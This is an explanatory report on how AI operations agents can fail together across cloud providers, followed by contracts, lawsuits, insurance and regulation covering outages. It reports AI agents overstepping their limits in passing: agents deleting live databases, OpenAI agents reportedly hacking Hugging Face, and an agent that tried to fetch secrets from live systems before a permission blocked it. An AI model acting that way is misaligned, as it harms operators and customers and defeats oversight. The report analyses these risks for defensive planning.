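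The paper concludes that reviewing actions afterwards does nothing to reduce irreversible harm, so operators must remove the dangerous permission or limit how many agents are exposed. This follows from its assumption that review always comes too late. Engineers can sometimes make time for review, as Railway did when it delayed database deletions by 48 hours to give customers time to discover mistakes.

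### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models would help only if the models failed differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second data set, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models from different companies also tended to share errors.

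Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributes such agreement to a flaw in the test.

Writing computer programs is closer to an operations agent's work, and a program's output is either right or wrong. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had five coding tools with 23 models write the same program in three languages. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The 48 programs that passed a screening test then ran on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs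 made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contained them. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also let every trio of programs vote on the answer, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They call this strong evidence for using several versions. But a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, and voting is very good at correcting for one bad program. Voting helped little when two of the three programs had the common error, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

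Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems in all. About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, rising to 72% on unusual inputs such as extreme values. This is worrying for infrastructure, where outages often begin with unusual conditions. Voting among five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with only 24% for five programs from one model.

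*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring the chance that all twenty operators fail. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about half that rate, so measuring pairs can understate the risk that everyone fails. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some may have been too hard. The danger also depends on how agents fail, because an agent that stops when it can't find a fault is much less dangerous than one that confidently makes the wrong change.

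### How far these tests apply to operations

These studies show that different models often fail on the same task, but they don't measure how often agents at different organisations will face the same task at the same time. Most of an operator's faults come from its own settings and software, so a shared weakness would usually cause failures on different days. The results apply best when one event, such as a cloud outage, gives thousands of agents nearly the same problem.

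Tests of cloud diagnosis suggest that models could share errors there too. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that models often invent plausible causes. In one case, a model blamed a file-upload failure on a general "backend service, API, or database" problem when the cause was a change to a load balancer's configuration. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that found useful evidence but misread it, or stuck with an early theory after the case for it weakened. Neither study measured whether different models made the same wrong diagnosis.

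SREGym's results could provide a first estimate of how often agents fail in the same way, because every combination of agent and model was tested on the same 90 faults. Researchers could count how often two agents failed on the same fault, and how often they attempted the same harmful repair. The second count matters more, because two agents can fail on the same fault with very different effects on everyone else.

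### Engineers and ordinary software also fail together

Engineers share training, manuals and habits, so they also share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same missile-interceptor program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Some evidence suggests that AI models make more similar errors than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human figures come from other research, and forecasting is different from repairing servers. A fairer test would give engineers and agents the same faults to repair.

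Whether agents add to the shared risk also depends on what they replace. The CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers because they ran identical code, so failures in ordinary software can already be about as correlated as possible. An agent that replaces identical scripts might reduce the risk, since it may respond differently each time. But if one model replaces the judgement of engineers at twenty separate firms, the risk probably rises. Agents can also act within minutes, which leaves other operators less time to learn from the first operator's failure.

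### Agents that react to one another

Agents can cause a joint failure even when each makes a reasonable decision. Suppose twenty operators each use five units of computing capacity in one cloud region, and a second region has 40 units free. When the first region slows down, any eight of their agents could safely move their work to the second. If all twenty move, they need 100 units and overload it. Each agent then finds that its new region is failing and may move again. Race conditions between automated programs can do similar damage without AI, as happened in AWS's October 2025 outage.

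*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, imagines a disaster in 2028 in which agents at cloud companies mistake customers arriving from another provider for a cyberattack and lock them out. The essay presents this as fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a failure is, but providers could test for it by running their own defensive agents and customers' repair agents in the same simulation.

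Nagaraj and Lee model how agents react to each other by having each agent add a fixed share of the average harm around it to its own. If the share is one half, the total harm doubles. In a large group, this reaction makes a common shock worse but doesn't create one. That result changes if agents react more strongly under stress. In their example, the share rises from 10% in normal periods to 60% in bad ones, and harm in the worst 5% of periods is 0.29, compared with an average of 0.17. The agents in this example share no model, so using different models would not remove the risk. Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents react more strongly under stress, which experiments could test by giving agents less time or conflicting information.

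Shared information can also mislead agents. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with AI traders. When the information was accurate, having more AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every trader the same false commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When AI traders made up the whole market, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. A cloud provider's mistaken status message might mislead thousands of repair agents in the same way, although the paper leaves open whether its results apply outside finance.

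Some agents also exchange messages directly, as New Relic's and Amazon's do when they investigate an incident together. Nagaraj and Lee treat messages as a second way for harm to spread. In one example, each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average through shared credentials, so an outbreak would die out. Messages add another 0.4, for a total of 1.2, so the outbreak can reach 31% of the agents. This assumes that an agent misled by a message can spread harm both ways. Separate credentials would not stop harm from spreading through messages, so agents also need a way to distinguish an operator's instruction from text sent by another agent.

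### Repair agents that need the failed cloud

An agent that needs a cloud to run can't repair that cloud when it fails. On 15 November 2026, AWS was investigating connection problems in Northern Virginia that also affected the AI agent Kiro and a sign-in service, according to outages.live's *AWS* (2026), a copy of Amazon's status messages. An operator that relied on Kiro for repairs might have lost both its agent and its access at the same time. The page covers only the first eight minutes and rates the service as degraded, so it does not establish that anyone was unable to make a repair.

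The model is only one of the things an agent needs in an outage.

| What the agent needs | How it can fail with the cloud | Possible preparation |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The model runs in the failed region | A second model hosted elsewhere |
| Sign-in | The identity service stops | Emergency credentials kept offline |
| Logs | The log store is unreachable | A recent copy with another provider |
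| Approval | The request travels by email or chat | A telephone call and a local console |

Buying agents from two suppliers may not remove the shared dependence, because both suppliers might run on the same cloud. Emergency credentials also create a new danger, because they must work when the normal checks are down. Anyone who steals them, or any agent that finds them, may be able to do serious damage.

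An operator could find hidden dependencies by blocking the agent's access to one cloud region during a drill and asking it to repair a test system. The drill should also block the identity service, since an agent that is already signed in might otherwise appear not to need that service.

### Different models, staggered updates and control without AI

Suppose ten of the twenty operators switch to a second model, and each model has a 0.1% monthly chance of a failure that affects every operator using it. If these failures are independent, the chance that all twenty operators fail falls to about one in a million, while the chance that at least ten fail doubles to about 0.2%. This is usually a good trade, because the unaffected operators can help the others. But if half of the shared risk comes from mistakes that both models make, the chance that all twenty fail drops only by half, to about 0.05%.

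A second model also costs money to test and maintain, and it may be worse than the first. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Few operators are likely to choose a weaker model voluntarily for the sake of variety, because they would get worse results while much of the benefit would go to others.

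Operators may not know which risks they share. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study funded by Microsoft, warns that suppliers may keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when components interact. Nagaraj and Lee propose a register of each agent's model, prompts, tools and credentials. A register would be cheap compared with running two models and would show where a second model might reduce the risk.

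Staggered updates cost less than separate models and work even if everyone prefers the same model. If two of twenty operators receive an update a week before the rest, a fault that appears within days should affect only those two. However, the others have to wait for improvements, including urgent security fixes. Staggering also doesn't protect operators from a defect that stays hidden for months, as Microsoft's did in 2026. The early group should therefore include operators with unusual systems and heavy loads, and suppliers should keep the old version available so operators can return to it.

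Controls that don't use AI protect best against a fault in the models. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a study of AI in investment management, warns that many agents running on one model can become "a single hidden bet", and recommends combining them with fixed programs whose behaviour does not depend on the model. A cloud operator could keep a tested script that restores the last working configuration and a switch that stops every agent from making changes.

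Fixed programs and engineers can share faults too. In Spain, incorrect protection settings at separate power plants helped a blackout spread. A manual fallback is useful even if people make as many mistakes as the agent, because it is likely to fail for different reasons. But it requires staff who still know how to do the work, and they may lose practice as agents take over routine repairs. An operator can check whether its engineers have kept their skills by turning the agents off for an afternoon and timing them as they fix an ordinary fault.

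## Who pays now: contracts, lawsuits and insurance

The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 cost employers and users roughly $7 billion (CBS News, *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters*, 2026). Microsoft expects to lose less than $500 million in revenue. Customers bear most of the cost of such an outage because contracts limit what the provider owes them, lawsuits are slow and uncertain, and insurers pay for only a small part of the rest.

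### What a cloud contract promises

Cloud providers split the work of keeping a service running with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The provider looks after the buildings, the machines and the software it sells, while the customer looks after its own data, settings, passwords and permissions. If a data centre loses power, the provider is responsible, but if a hospital gives an agent permission to delete its database, the hospital usually is. The provider does nearly all the work for ready-made email.

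The provider also promises a level of availability, the share of the month that the service works. In the December 2025 edition of its service level agreement, Microsoft (2025) offers a service credit, which reduces the bill, if Exchange Online is available for less than 99.9% of the month. Customers keep the edition that was current when they last renewed, so this one still applied in November 2026 to anyone who had renewed for a year in December 2025. Financial Express' *Microsoft outage Compensation deadline* gives the same credit levels for the November outage.

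| Availability in the month | Downtime in a 30-day month | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 99.9% | More than 43 minutes | 25% of the fee |
| Below 99% | More than 7 hours 12 minutes | 50% |
| Below 95% | More than 36 hours | 100% |

These credits are the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" for poor availability. Microsoft does not compensate customers for lost revenue, operating costs or indirect losses, such as the sales a shop misses because its promotional emails did not arrive.

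Cloud contracts usually also cap the provider's total liability to a customer, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. The cap matters mainly for problems other than downtime, such as the provider losing a customer's data.

Customers receive the credit only if they claim it. Claims for the November outage are due by 31 December 2026 and must include the times of the disruption and the number and location of affected users. Customers who bought through a reseller must ask the reseller to file the claim. Home users on Personal and Family plans have no right to a credit. Cybernews' *Microsoft outage* (2026) quotes a customer who received $900 for an earlier outage after three months and many emails. This is only one customer's account, but a small firm might reasonably decide that a claim is not worth the trouble.

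### What the credit is worth

If all 1,000 of a customer's users lost email for the full 23 hours and 50 minutes, availability over November's 720 hours was 96.7%, and the customer can claim half of its monthly fee for email. At an assumed price of $5 per user per month, the credit is $2,500.

Suppose that each user lost one hour of work over the two days, and that an hour costs the employer $40. The lost work comes to $40,000, or 16 times the credit. The credit would pay for less than four minutes of each person's time. Even a credit worth half the price of a $30 software bundle would pay for only about 23 minutes, and Microsoft credits only the fee for the service that failed.

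The number of affected users makes little difference to the credit percentage. Microsoft multiplies the length of an outage by the number of users it affected, so if only 500 of the 1,000 users had lost email, availability would have been 98.3% and the credit still 50%. The credit would have dropped to 25% if fewer than about 300 had lost email. The definition of downtime could matter more. Exchange Online counts as down only when users can't send or receive email in the web version of Outlook, so a customer whose staff lost only the desktop program might get no credit.

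Credits also give a provider only a weak reason to restore service quickly. Once an outage has lasted more than 7 hours and 12 minutes, the credit Microsoft owes a fully affected customer stays the same until the 36th hour. Microsoft has other reasons to end the outage, including the fear of losing customers.

Zoller and Stephan (2026), in *Microsoft-Aktie versucht sich an leichter Erholung*, report that Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, put the lost revenue at between just over $200 million and nearly $500 million. That figure may already include the credits, which Zoller and Stephan count as an additional cost, because a credit lowers the customer's bill and therefore Microsoft's revenue. Across 430 million users, $500 million is a little over $1 each, while Anderson's estimate of the damage is about $16 each.

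### Who answers for an agent's actions

A customer can claim a credit for a failure inside Microsoft's service without knowing or proving what caused it. If one of Microsoft's own agents had brought down Exchange Online in November, customers would have received the same credit as they did for a software defect. Microsoft also owes no more in credits when a failure results from a reckless change rather than bad luck.

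The terms are much less favourable when the customer runs the agent. Microsoft gives no credit for downtime caused by operations that the customer starts, such as restarting a server, triggering failover or changing the amount of computing power, or for failures that result from "faulty input, instructions, or arguments". If the hospital's Azure SRE Agent restarted the wrong server and took the appointment system down for a day, Microsoft would probably treat the restart as the hospital's own and refuse a credit, even though Microsoft built the agent.

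This is an inference, because the general terms do not address AI agents. They exclude failures caused by unauthorised actions of the customer's "employees, agents, contractors, or vendors", but "agents" in a contract normally means people or firms that act on someone's behalf. The hospital could argue that it never started the restart, particularly if the agent was in Autonomous mode. Microsoft could reply that the hospital chose that mode and granted the permissions. Either argument could succeed, but the hospital's is harder to make.

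The December 2025 edition also does not cover the agent's own availability. It does not list Azure SRE Agent among its covered services, so a customer whose agent stopped working during an outage could not have claimed a credit under it for that failure.

### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

A customer that wants more than its contract offers can go to court. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024, which Delta says cost it about $500 million and led it to cancel more than 7,000 flights. In May 2025, a Georgia state judge let Delta pursue most of its claims, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), but that decision did not establish that they are true. The case was still going in January 2026, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed as cybersecurity firm welcomes court*.

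A liability cap can matter more than who was at fault. Suppose an airline pays $5 million a year for security software under a contract that caps damages at one year's fees. Even if the airline proves that the supplier's carelessness cost it $500 million, it can recover only 1% of that.

Courts in many American states will not let a company use a contract to cap its liability for gross negligence. Ordinary negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, while gross negligence is a much more serious failure, such as ignoring an obvious danger. A supplier that tested an update but missed a subtle error would probably keep the protection of its cap, but it might lose that protection if it sent an untested update to millions of computers at once.

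Citing former employees, CrowdStrike's shareholders similarly alleged that the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". Judge Robert Pitman dismissed their lawsuit in January 2026, partly because they had not plausibly shown that CrowdStrike intended to deceive investors. The dismissal is a poor guide to Delta's chances, because securities fraud requires an intent to deceive, or something close to it, while a company can be grossly negligent without deceiving anyone.

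Delta's own conduct may also reduce any damages it wins, because a court can usually lower an award if the claimant failed to take reasonable steps to limit its loss. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both claim the airline rejected their offers of help.

Suppliers of operations agents may find it harder to rely on liability caps as warnings accumulate. After the deletions at PocketOS and SaaStr, a supplier could hardly argue that nobody foresaw an agent wiping a live database. If it still sold an agent that could wipe one without confirmation, a customer would have a stronger argument for gross negligence than the first victims had. The supplier would reply that the customer granted the permissions. Amazon made a similar argument when it blamed the Cost Explorer outage on user error.

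### Passengers and patients

People who have no contract with the company at fault are not normally bound by the liability cap in its contracts. They usually have to sue for negligence, which means proving that the company owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their harm. British and American courts often reject such claims from people who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage.

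Airline passengers delayed by the CrowdStrike outage sued the company directly. Judge Pitman dismissed their case in June 2025, ruling that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims, and they have appealed. The Act concerns airlines and would not block a claim by a hospital patient, so Computer Weekly seems to go too far in concluding that the ruling effectively shields CrowdStrike from consumer lawsuits over disruption at its customers.

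An injured patient has a better claim in principle, and could sue both the hospital and the supplier. Product liability statutes may offer another basis for a claim. But it would often be difficult to prove that the outage caused the injury. In the ransomware study by Neprash and colleagues, an attack raised the death rate among hospital patients by about a third, so only about one in four deaths during an attack was due to it. A court normally requires proof that the attack more likely than not caused the death, so the patient's family would need evidence from the individual case, such as an allergy warning that the doctor could not see.

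### What outage insurance covers

A company's ordinary property insurance is unlikely to cover losses from a cyber incident. After the CrowdStrike outage, Reinsurance News quoted the credit-rating firm Morningstar DBRS as saying that business-interruption cover in property policies typically excludes cyber events, including accidental ones. Companies need a separate cyber policy, and some of those cover only malicious attacks, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026). Tom Dryden of the insurance broker McGill and Partners said competition among insurers had made cover for accidental failures at large technology providers common. A customer still has to check that its own policy includes it.

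Most of these policies also have a waiting period, which is how long an outage must last before the insurer pays. The reinsurance broker Marsh Re puts it at four hours for small firms and 12 hours or more for large ones. If a policy paid only for losses after the first 12 hours of the November outage, a London firm's cover would have started at 4:20 a.m. on Friday and could have included just over seven hours of that working day. A New York firm's cover would have started at 11:20 p.m. on Thursday, too late for that afternoon's losses. Email returned at 11:10 a.m. New York time on Friday, so the policy could have covered only about two working hours there.

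Because of waiting periods, faster repairs would also shift some of the cost of outages from insurers to customers. If Microsoft meets its target of resolving incidents within an hour, customers will lose far less in each outage but bear nearly all of that loss themselves.

After the waiting period, the company must still prove that it lost profit or had extra expenses. Andrea DeField, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, asks whether companies lost revenue in November or only received it later. A shop that sells through promotional emails might be able to prove lost sales. An accountant whose clients waited until Monday for a reply probably could not, although a client might claim against the accountant over a missed deadline.

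Insurers can also dispute a claim by arguing that someone else has already paid for the loss. United Airlines' cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed nothing for losses from the CrowdStrike outage because third parties had fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

Shared outages are especially difficult for insurers because many customers claim at once. Insurance works well for office fires because only a few policyholders have one in any year and everyone's premiums cover the losses. If a cloud failure costs 2,000 policyholders $500,000 each, the insurer owes $1 billion for a single event. Insurers can protect themselves by capping payouts for systemic events at a lower amount. For example, a policy might pay up to $5 million if the company's own servers fail but only $1 million if a cloud failure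 affects thousands of companies, even though the company can do less to prevent the cloud failure.

### Why the loss estimates are so far apart

Morningstar DBRS estimated that insurers would pay $300 million to $500 million for the November outage, which is 4% to 7% of the $7 billion in lost productivity that Anderson estimated. Most of that lost productivity is not covered by any policy. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *DBRS Morningstar* (2026) reports the rating firm's warning that businesses would have to bear whatever their policies did not cover.

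Anderson assumed that most of the 430 million users suffered only inconvenience. According to Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft podrían haber costado unos 6.300*, the firm calculated that up to 26 million users on Thursday and 51 million on Friday were disrupted enough to cause economic losses. Dividing $7 billion by those 77 million user-days gives about $91 a day for each seriously disrupted user. That figure is plausible for someone who could do little work without email, but too high for someone who caught up the following week. The number of disrupted users is a rough guess, and the firm's president, Patrick Anderson, called the estimate a starting point.

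The insured losses are uncertain too. Morningstar DBRS made its estimate during the outage, before it could know how long the outage would last, according to Teleborsa's *Blackout Microsoft, Morningstar DBRS stima danni assicurati tra 300 e 500 milioni* (2026). CyberCube later put the insured loss at less than $100 million, with a cautious upper limit of $350 million, according to Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365*. It reasoned that companies had quickly switched to other ways of communicating and that nobody had lost data. Shalom Bublil of Kovrr, a firm that prices cyber risk, gave a preliminary figure of up to $700 million. CyberCube's estimate is probably the best of the three, because CyberCube made it after the service had recovered and considered how companies had coped.

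Earlier outages show a similar gap. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion (Claims Journal, 2024). The risk-modelling firm Moody's estimated a 95% chance that American insured losses from the AWS outage of October 2025 would not exceed $76 million (Ali, *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage*).

| Outage | Estimated total loss | Estimated insured loss |
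|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $5.4 billion (Fortune 500 only) | $400 million to $1.5 billion (CyberCube) |
| AWS, October 2025 | $500 million to $650 million (US companies) | $22 million on average (US, Moody's) |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | About $7 billion (worldwide) | Under $100 million (CyberCube) |

The AWS row is the fairest comparison because both figures cover the United States. It suggests that insurers paid about 4% of the loss. The CrowdStrike row shows a larger insured share, but its total leaves out every company outside the Fortune 500, so the true share was lower. The CrowdStrike outage may still have produced more insurance claims than the Microsoft outage because it stopped airlines from flying and shops from selling, and those companies could show lost income more easily than an office that spent a day without email.

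### When the cause is an AI agent

An operations agent's mistake would normally count as an accidental failure, so a policy that covers only attacks would not pay for it. Some insurers have also begun to exclude losses connected with AI, and the effect depends on the wording. An exclusion limited to false statements by a chatbot would leave an operations agent's mistakes covered. An exclusion for any loss "arising from" the use of AI might apply even to an outage in which an agent only recommended a bad change and an engineer approved it.

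Under a broad AI exclusion, large payouts would depend on whether an accident was classed as "user error" or "AI error". After an accident like the Cost Explorer outage, a company with such an exclusion would have a reason to emphasise the engineer's excess permissions, while its insurer would have a reason to emphasise the agent's role. The company's logs of who approved which action could be the deciding evidence.

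Customers of a shared service would have even less evidence. A hospital that loses its cloud service may not know whether an agent was involved, and the provider may never publish its investigation. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which would help the hospital, but a dispute could still delay payment for months. Before relying on such a policy, the hospital should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it covers an outage caused by a supplier's AI agent.

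## What the law requires of providers, operators and customers

A cloud contract can limit what a provider owes its customers, but it can't release the provider from its duties to the state. Laws in the EU, the UK and the US require some organisations to prevent outages, report them, submit to inspection or compensate people who are harmed. Most apply the same way whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent caused the outage. Several of these laws were still incomplete in early December 2026.

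| Rule | Who has duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive | Clouds, utilities, hospitals and others | Binding through national laws |
| DORA, the EU's regulation on technology risk in finance | Banks, insurers and their critical technology suppliers | Binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules for infrastructure | Suppliers and users of certain AI systems | Deferred to 2 December 2027 |
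| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Binding once the Treasury designates a supplier |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | Still before Parliament |
| CIRCIA, a US law on reporting cyber incidents | Companies in critical infrastructure | Binding only once a detailed rule from CISA takes effect |

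The documents that deal most directly with AI agents are mostly voluntary. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes government guidance that advises organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and states that a human remains accountable for what an agent does. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for responding when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). These practices cover incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI, so they don't directly address errors by agents operating in a live cloud. Companies can ignore such guidance without breaking the law, but Reed and colleagues point out that regulators are often more lenient with companies that followed their guidance.

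### Preventing failures

NIS2 covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as cloud computing, electricity and health care. Article 21 requires them, among other things, to keep backups, plan how to keep operating in a crisis and check their suppliers' security. The Dutch law implementing the directive took effect on 15 August 2026 and applies to about 8,100 organisations as well as government bodies, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026).

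These precautions have to be "appropriate and proportionate", so an outage doesn't by itself prove that a company broke the law. Suppose a cloud company's agent applies a bad network setting that causes an outage across a whole region. If the company had let the agent change every machine at once, a regulator could reasonably find its precautions inadequate. If the company had limited the agent to a small group of machines but a hidden defect let the change spread, it may have complied, even though its customers lost just as much.

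Banks have more specific duties under DORA. They must keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important service. They also remain responsible for managing supplier risks, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* explains.

In the UK, a bank must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can suffer without causing intolerable harm. Regulators can also hold senior managers personally responsible. In November 2026 the financial regulators began consulting on cyber guidance that would explain these duties without adding new rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). The law firm warns that a bank may exceed its tolerance by taking systems offline to contain an attack.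 An AI agent that shuts systems down for safety could also cause its operator to exceed a tolerance.

An operator is unlikely to escape its duties by blaming the agent. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data-protection regulator rejected the argument. The case is only a partial guide, because data-protection law holds an organisation responsible for the result. Where the duty is to take reasonable care, an operator could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

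### Is a cloud operations agent a "safety component"?

The strictest rules on AI in infrastructure will come from the EU's AI Act. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure can include a cloud, so whether a cloud operations agent is high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component".

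According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies under the European Commission's draft guidelines if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Most operations agents don't meet the first test, because suppliers sell them to keep software running. They might meet the second, since a bad repair could make a hospital's allergy records unavailable.

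But the Act's introductory text (recital 55) describes a narrower category, covering systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* similarly calls the category a narrow gateway, because a system must meet several conditions at once.

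An agent that manages fire suppression in a data centre would therefore probably count, and one that restarts a hospital's rented server probably would not. An agent with authority over a whole cloud region is the hardest case, because its failure could endanger patients, but only through a chain of other organisations, each of which should have a fallback. A court could reasonably decide either way, though the word "directly" in the recital favours the supplier. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so they won't settle the matter.

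Suppliers also have some control over whether an agent counts as high-risk, because its classification under the Act depends on the use they intend. A supplier could prohibit safety uses in its manual. If an operator used the agent for safety anyway, Article 25 could make the operator legally responsible as the supplier of a high-risk system. A hospital's technicians might take on a supplier's legal duties this way without realising it.

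If an agent is high-risk, its supplier must manage its risks, design it for human oversight and make it keep logs. Reed and colleagues list five duties for the organisation that uses it: follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, check the quality of the agent's input data, monitor it and keep its logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. They regard most of these as duties of care but consider the duty to suspend absolute. An operator would therefore need a safe way to stop an agent in the middle of a repair.

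None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU moved the start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. But developers can't test a model against the settings of every cloud where an agent may use the model.

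### Reporting failures

Under NIS2, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. For digital services, an outage of only 20 or 30 minutes can count as significant, according to Legal 500.

In the early warning, the organisation must say whether it suspects a malicious act, but it doesn't have to say whether an AI agent was involved. An agent's role may emerge only in the final report, which must describe the likely root cause. Regulators don't normally publish these reports, so a hospital could wait much longer than a month to learn that an agent caused its outage.

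A bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the outage makes personal data unavailable, a bank or hospital may also have to tell the data-protection authority within 72 hours. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, the EU's member states proposed a single entry point in each country for such reports in October 2026. They still have to negotiate the proposal with the European Parliament.

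The UK's existing rules for essential services cover equipment failure and human error as well as attacks, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would add requirements to send a notification within 24 hours and a report within 72 hours. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

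The Bill would also require cloud companies, data centres and managed IT providers to identify and inform customers likely to have been affected by an incident. But according to Business Quarter, this duty begins only after the provider has sent its full report to the regulator, and that may be up to three days after it noticed the failure. Most of the outages covered here were over by then. The notice could still help a hospital check its data afterwards, but the hospital would need another source of information to decide when to switch to paper records.

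Peers added a clause on AI agents after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. He objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had, and reports that a minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would cover. Miller's firm monitors AI agents and would benefit from stricter rules, but the wording is ambiguous. If an engineer approves an agent's bad repair without understanding it, the company could say that a person was in control throughout. Secondary legislation could clarify the wording, and the government plans to add it after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

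Miller also points out that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. An agent at his own firm tried to fetch secrets from live systems but was blocked, so no incident occurred. In February 2026 the shadow minister Ben Spencer moved an amendment that would have required incident reports to mention new kinds of failure involving machine learning, including failures whose effects were prevented, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). The government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Near misses are worth reporting because other operators can learn as much from a deletion that a permission blocked as from one that succeeded.

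American banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. Companies that provide services to banks must warn their bank customers as soon as possible about a disruption likely to last four hours or more. These rules cover accidents such as a failed upgrade. The main federal notification rule for hospitals covers the improper use or disclosure of patient records, so an outage that exposes no records would not normally trigger it.

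CIRCIA could narrow this gap by requiring companies in critical infrastructure, possibly including hospitals, to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours. But the Act defines an incident as something that endangers a system "without lawful authority". Those words fit an intruder better than an agent that makes a mistake with permissions its operator gave it. Unless CISA's rule settles this, a company could argue that it doesn't have to report such a mistake.

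### Submitting to inspection

Financial supervisors have the greatest powers to inspect cloud companies. On 18 November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated their first critical technology suppliers under DORA, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list has 19 firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. It also includes IBM, Oracle and SAP, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

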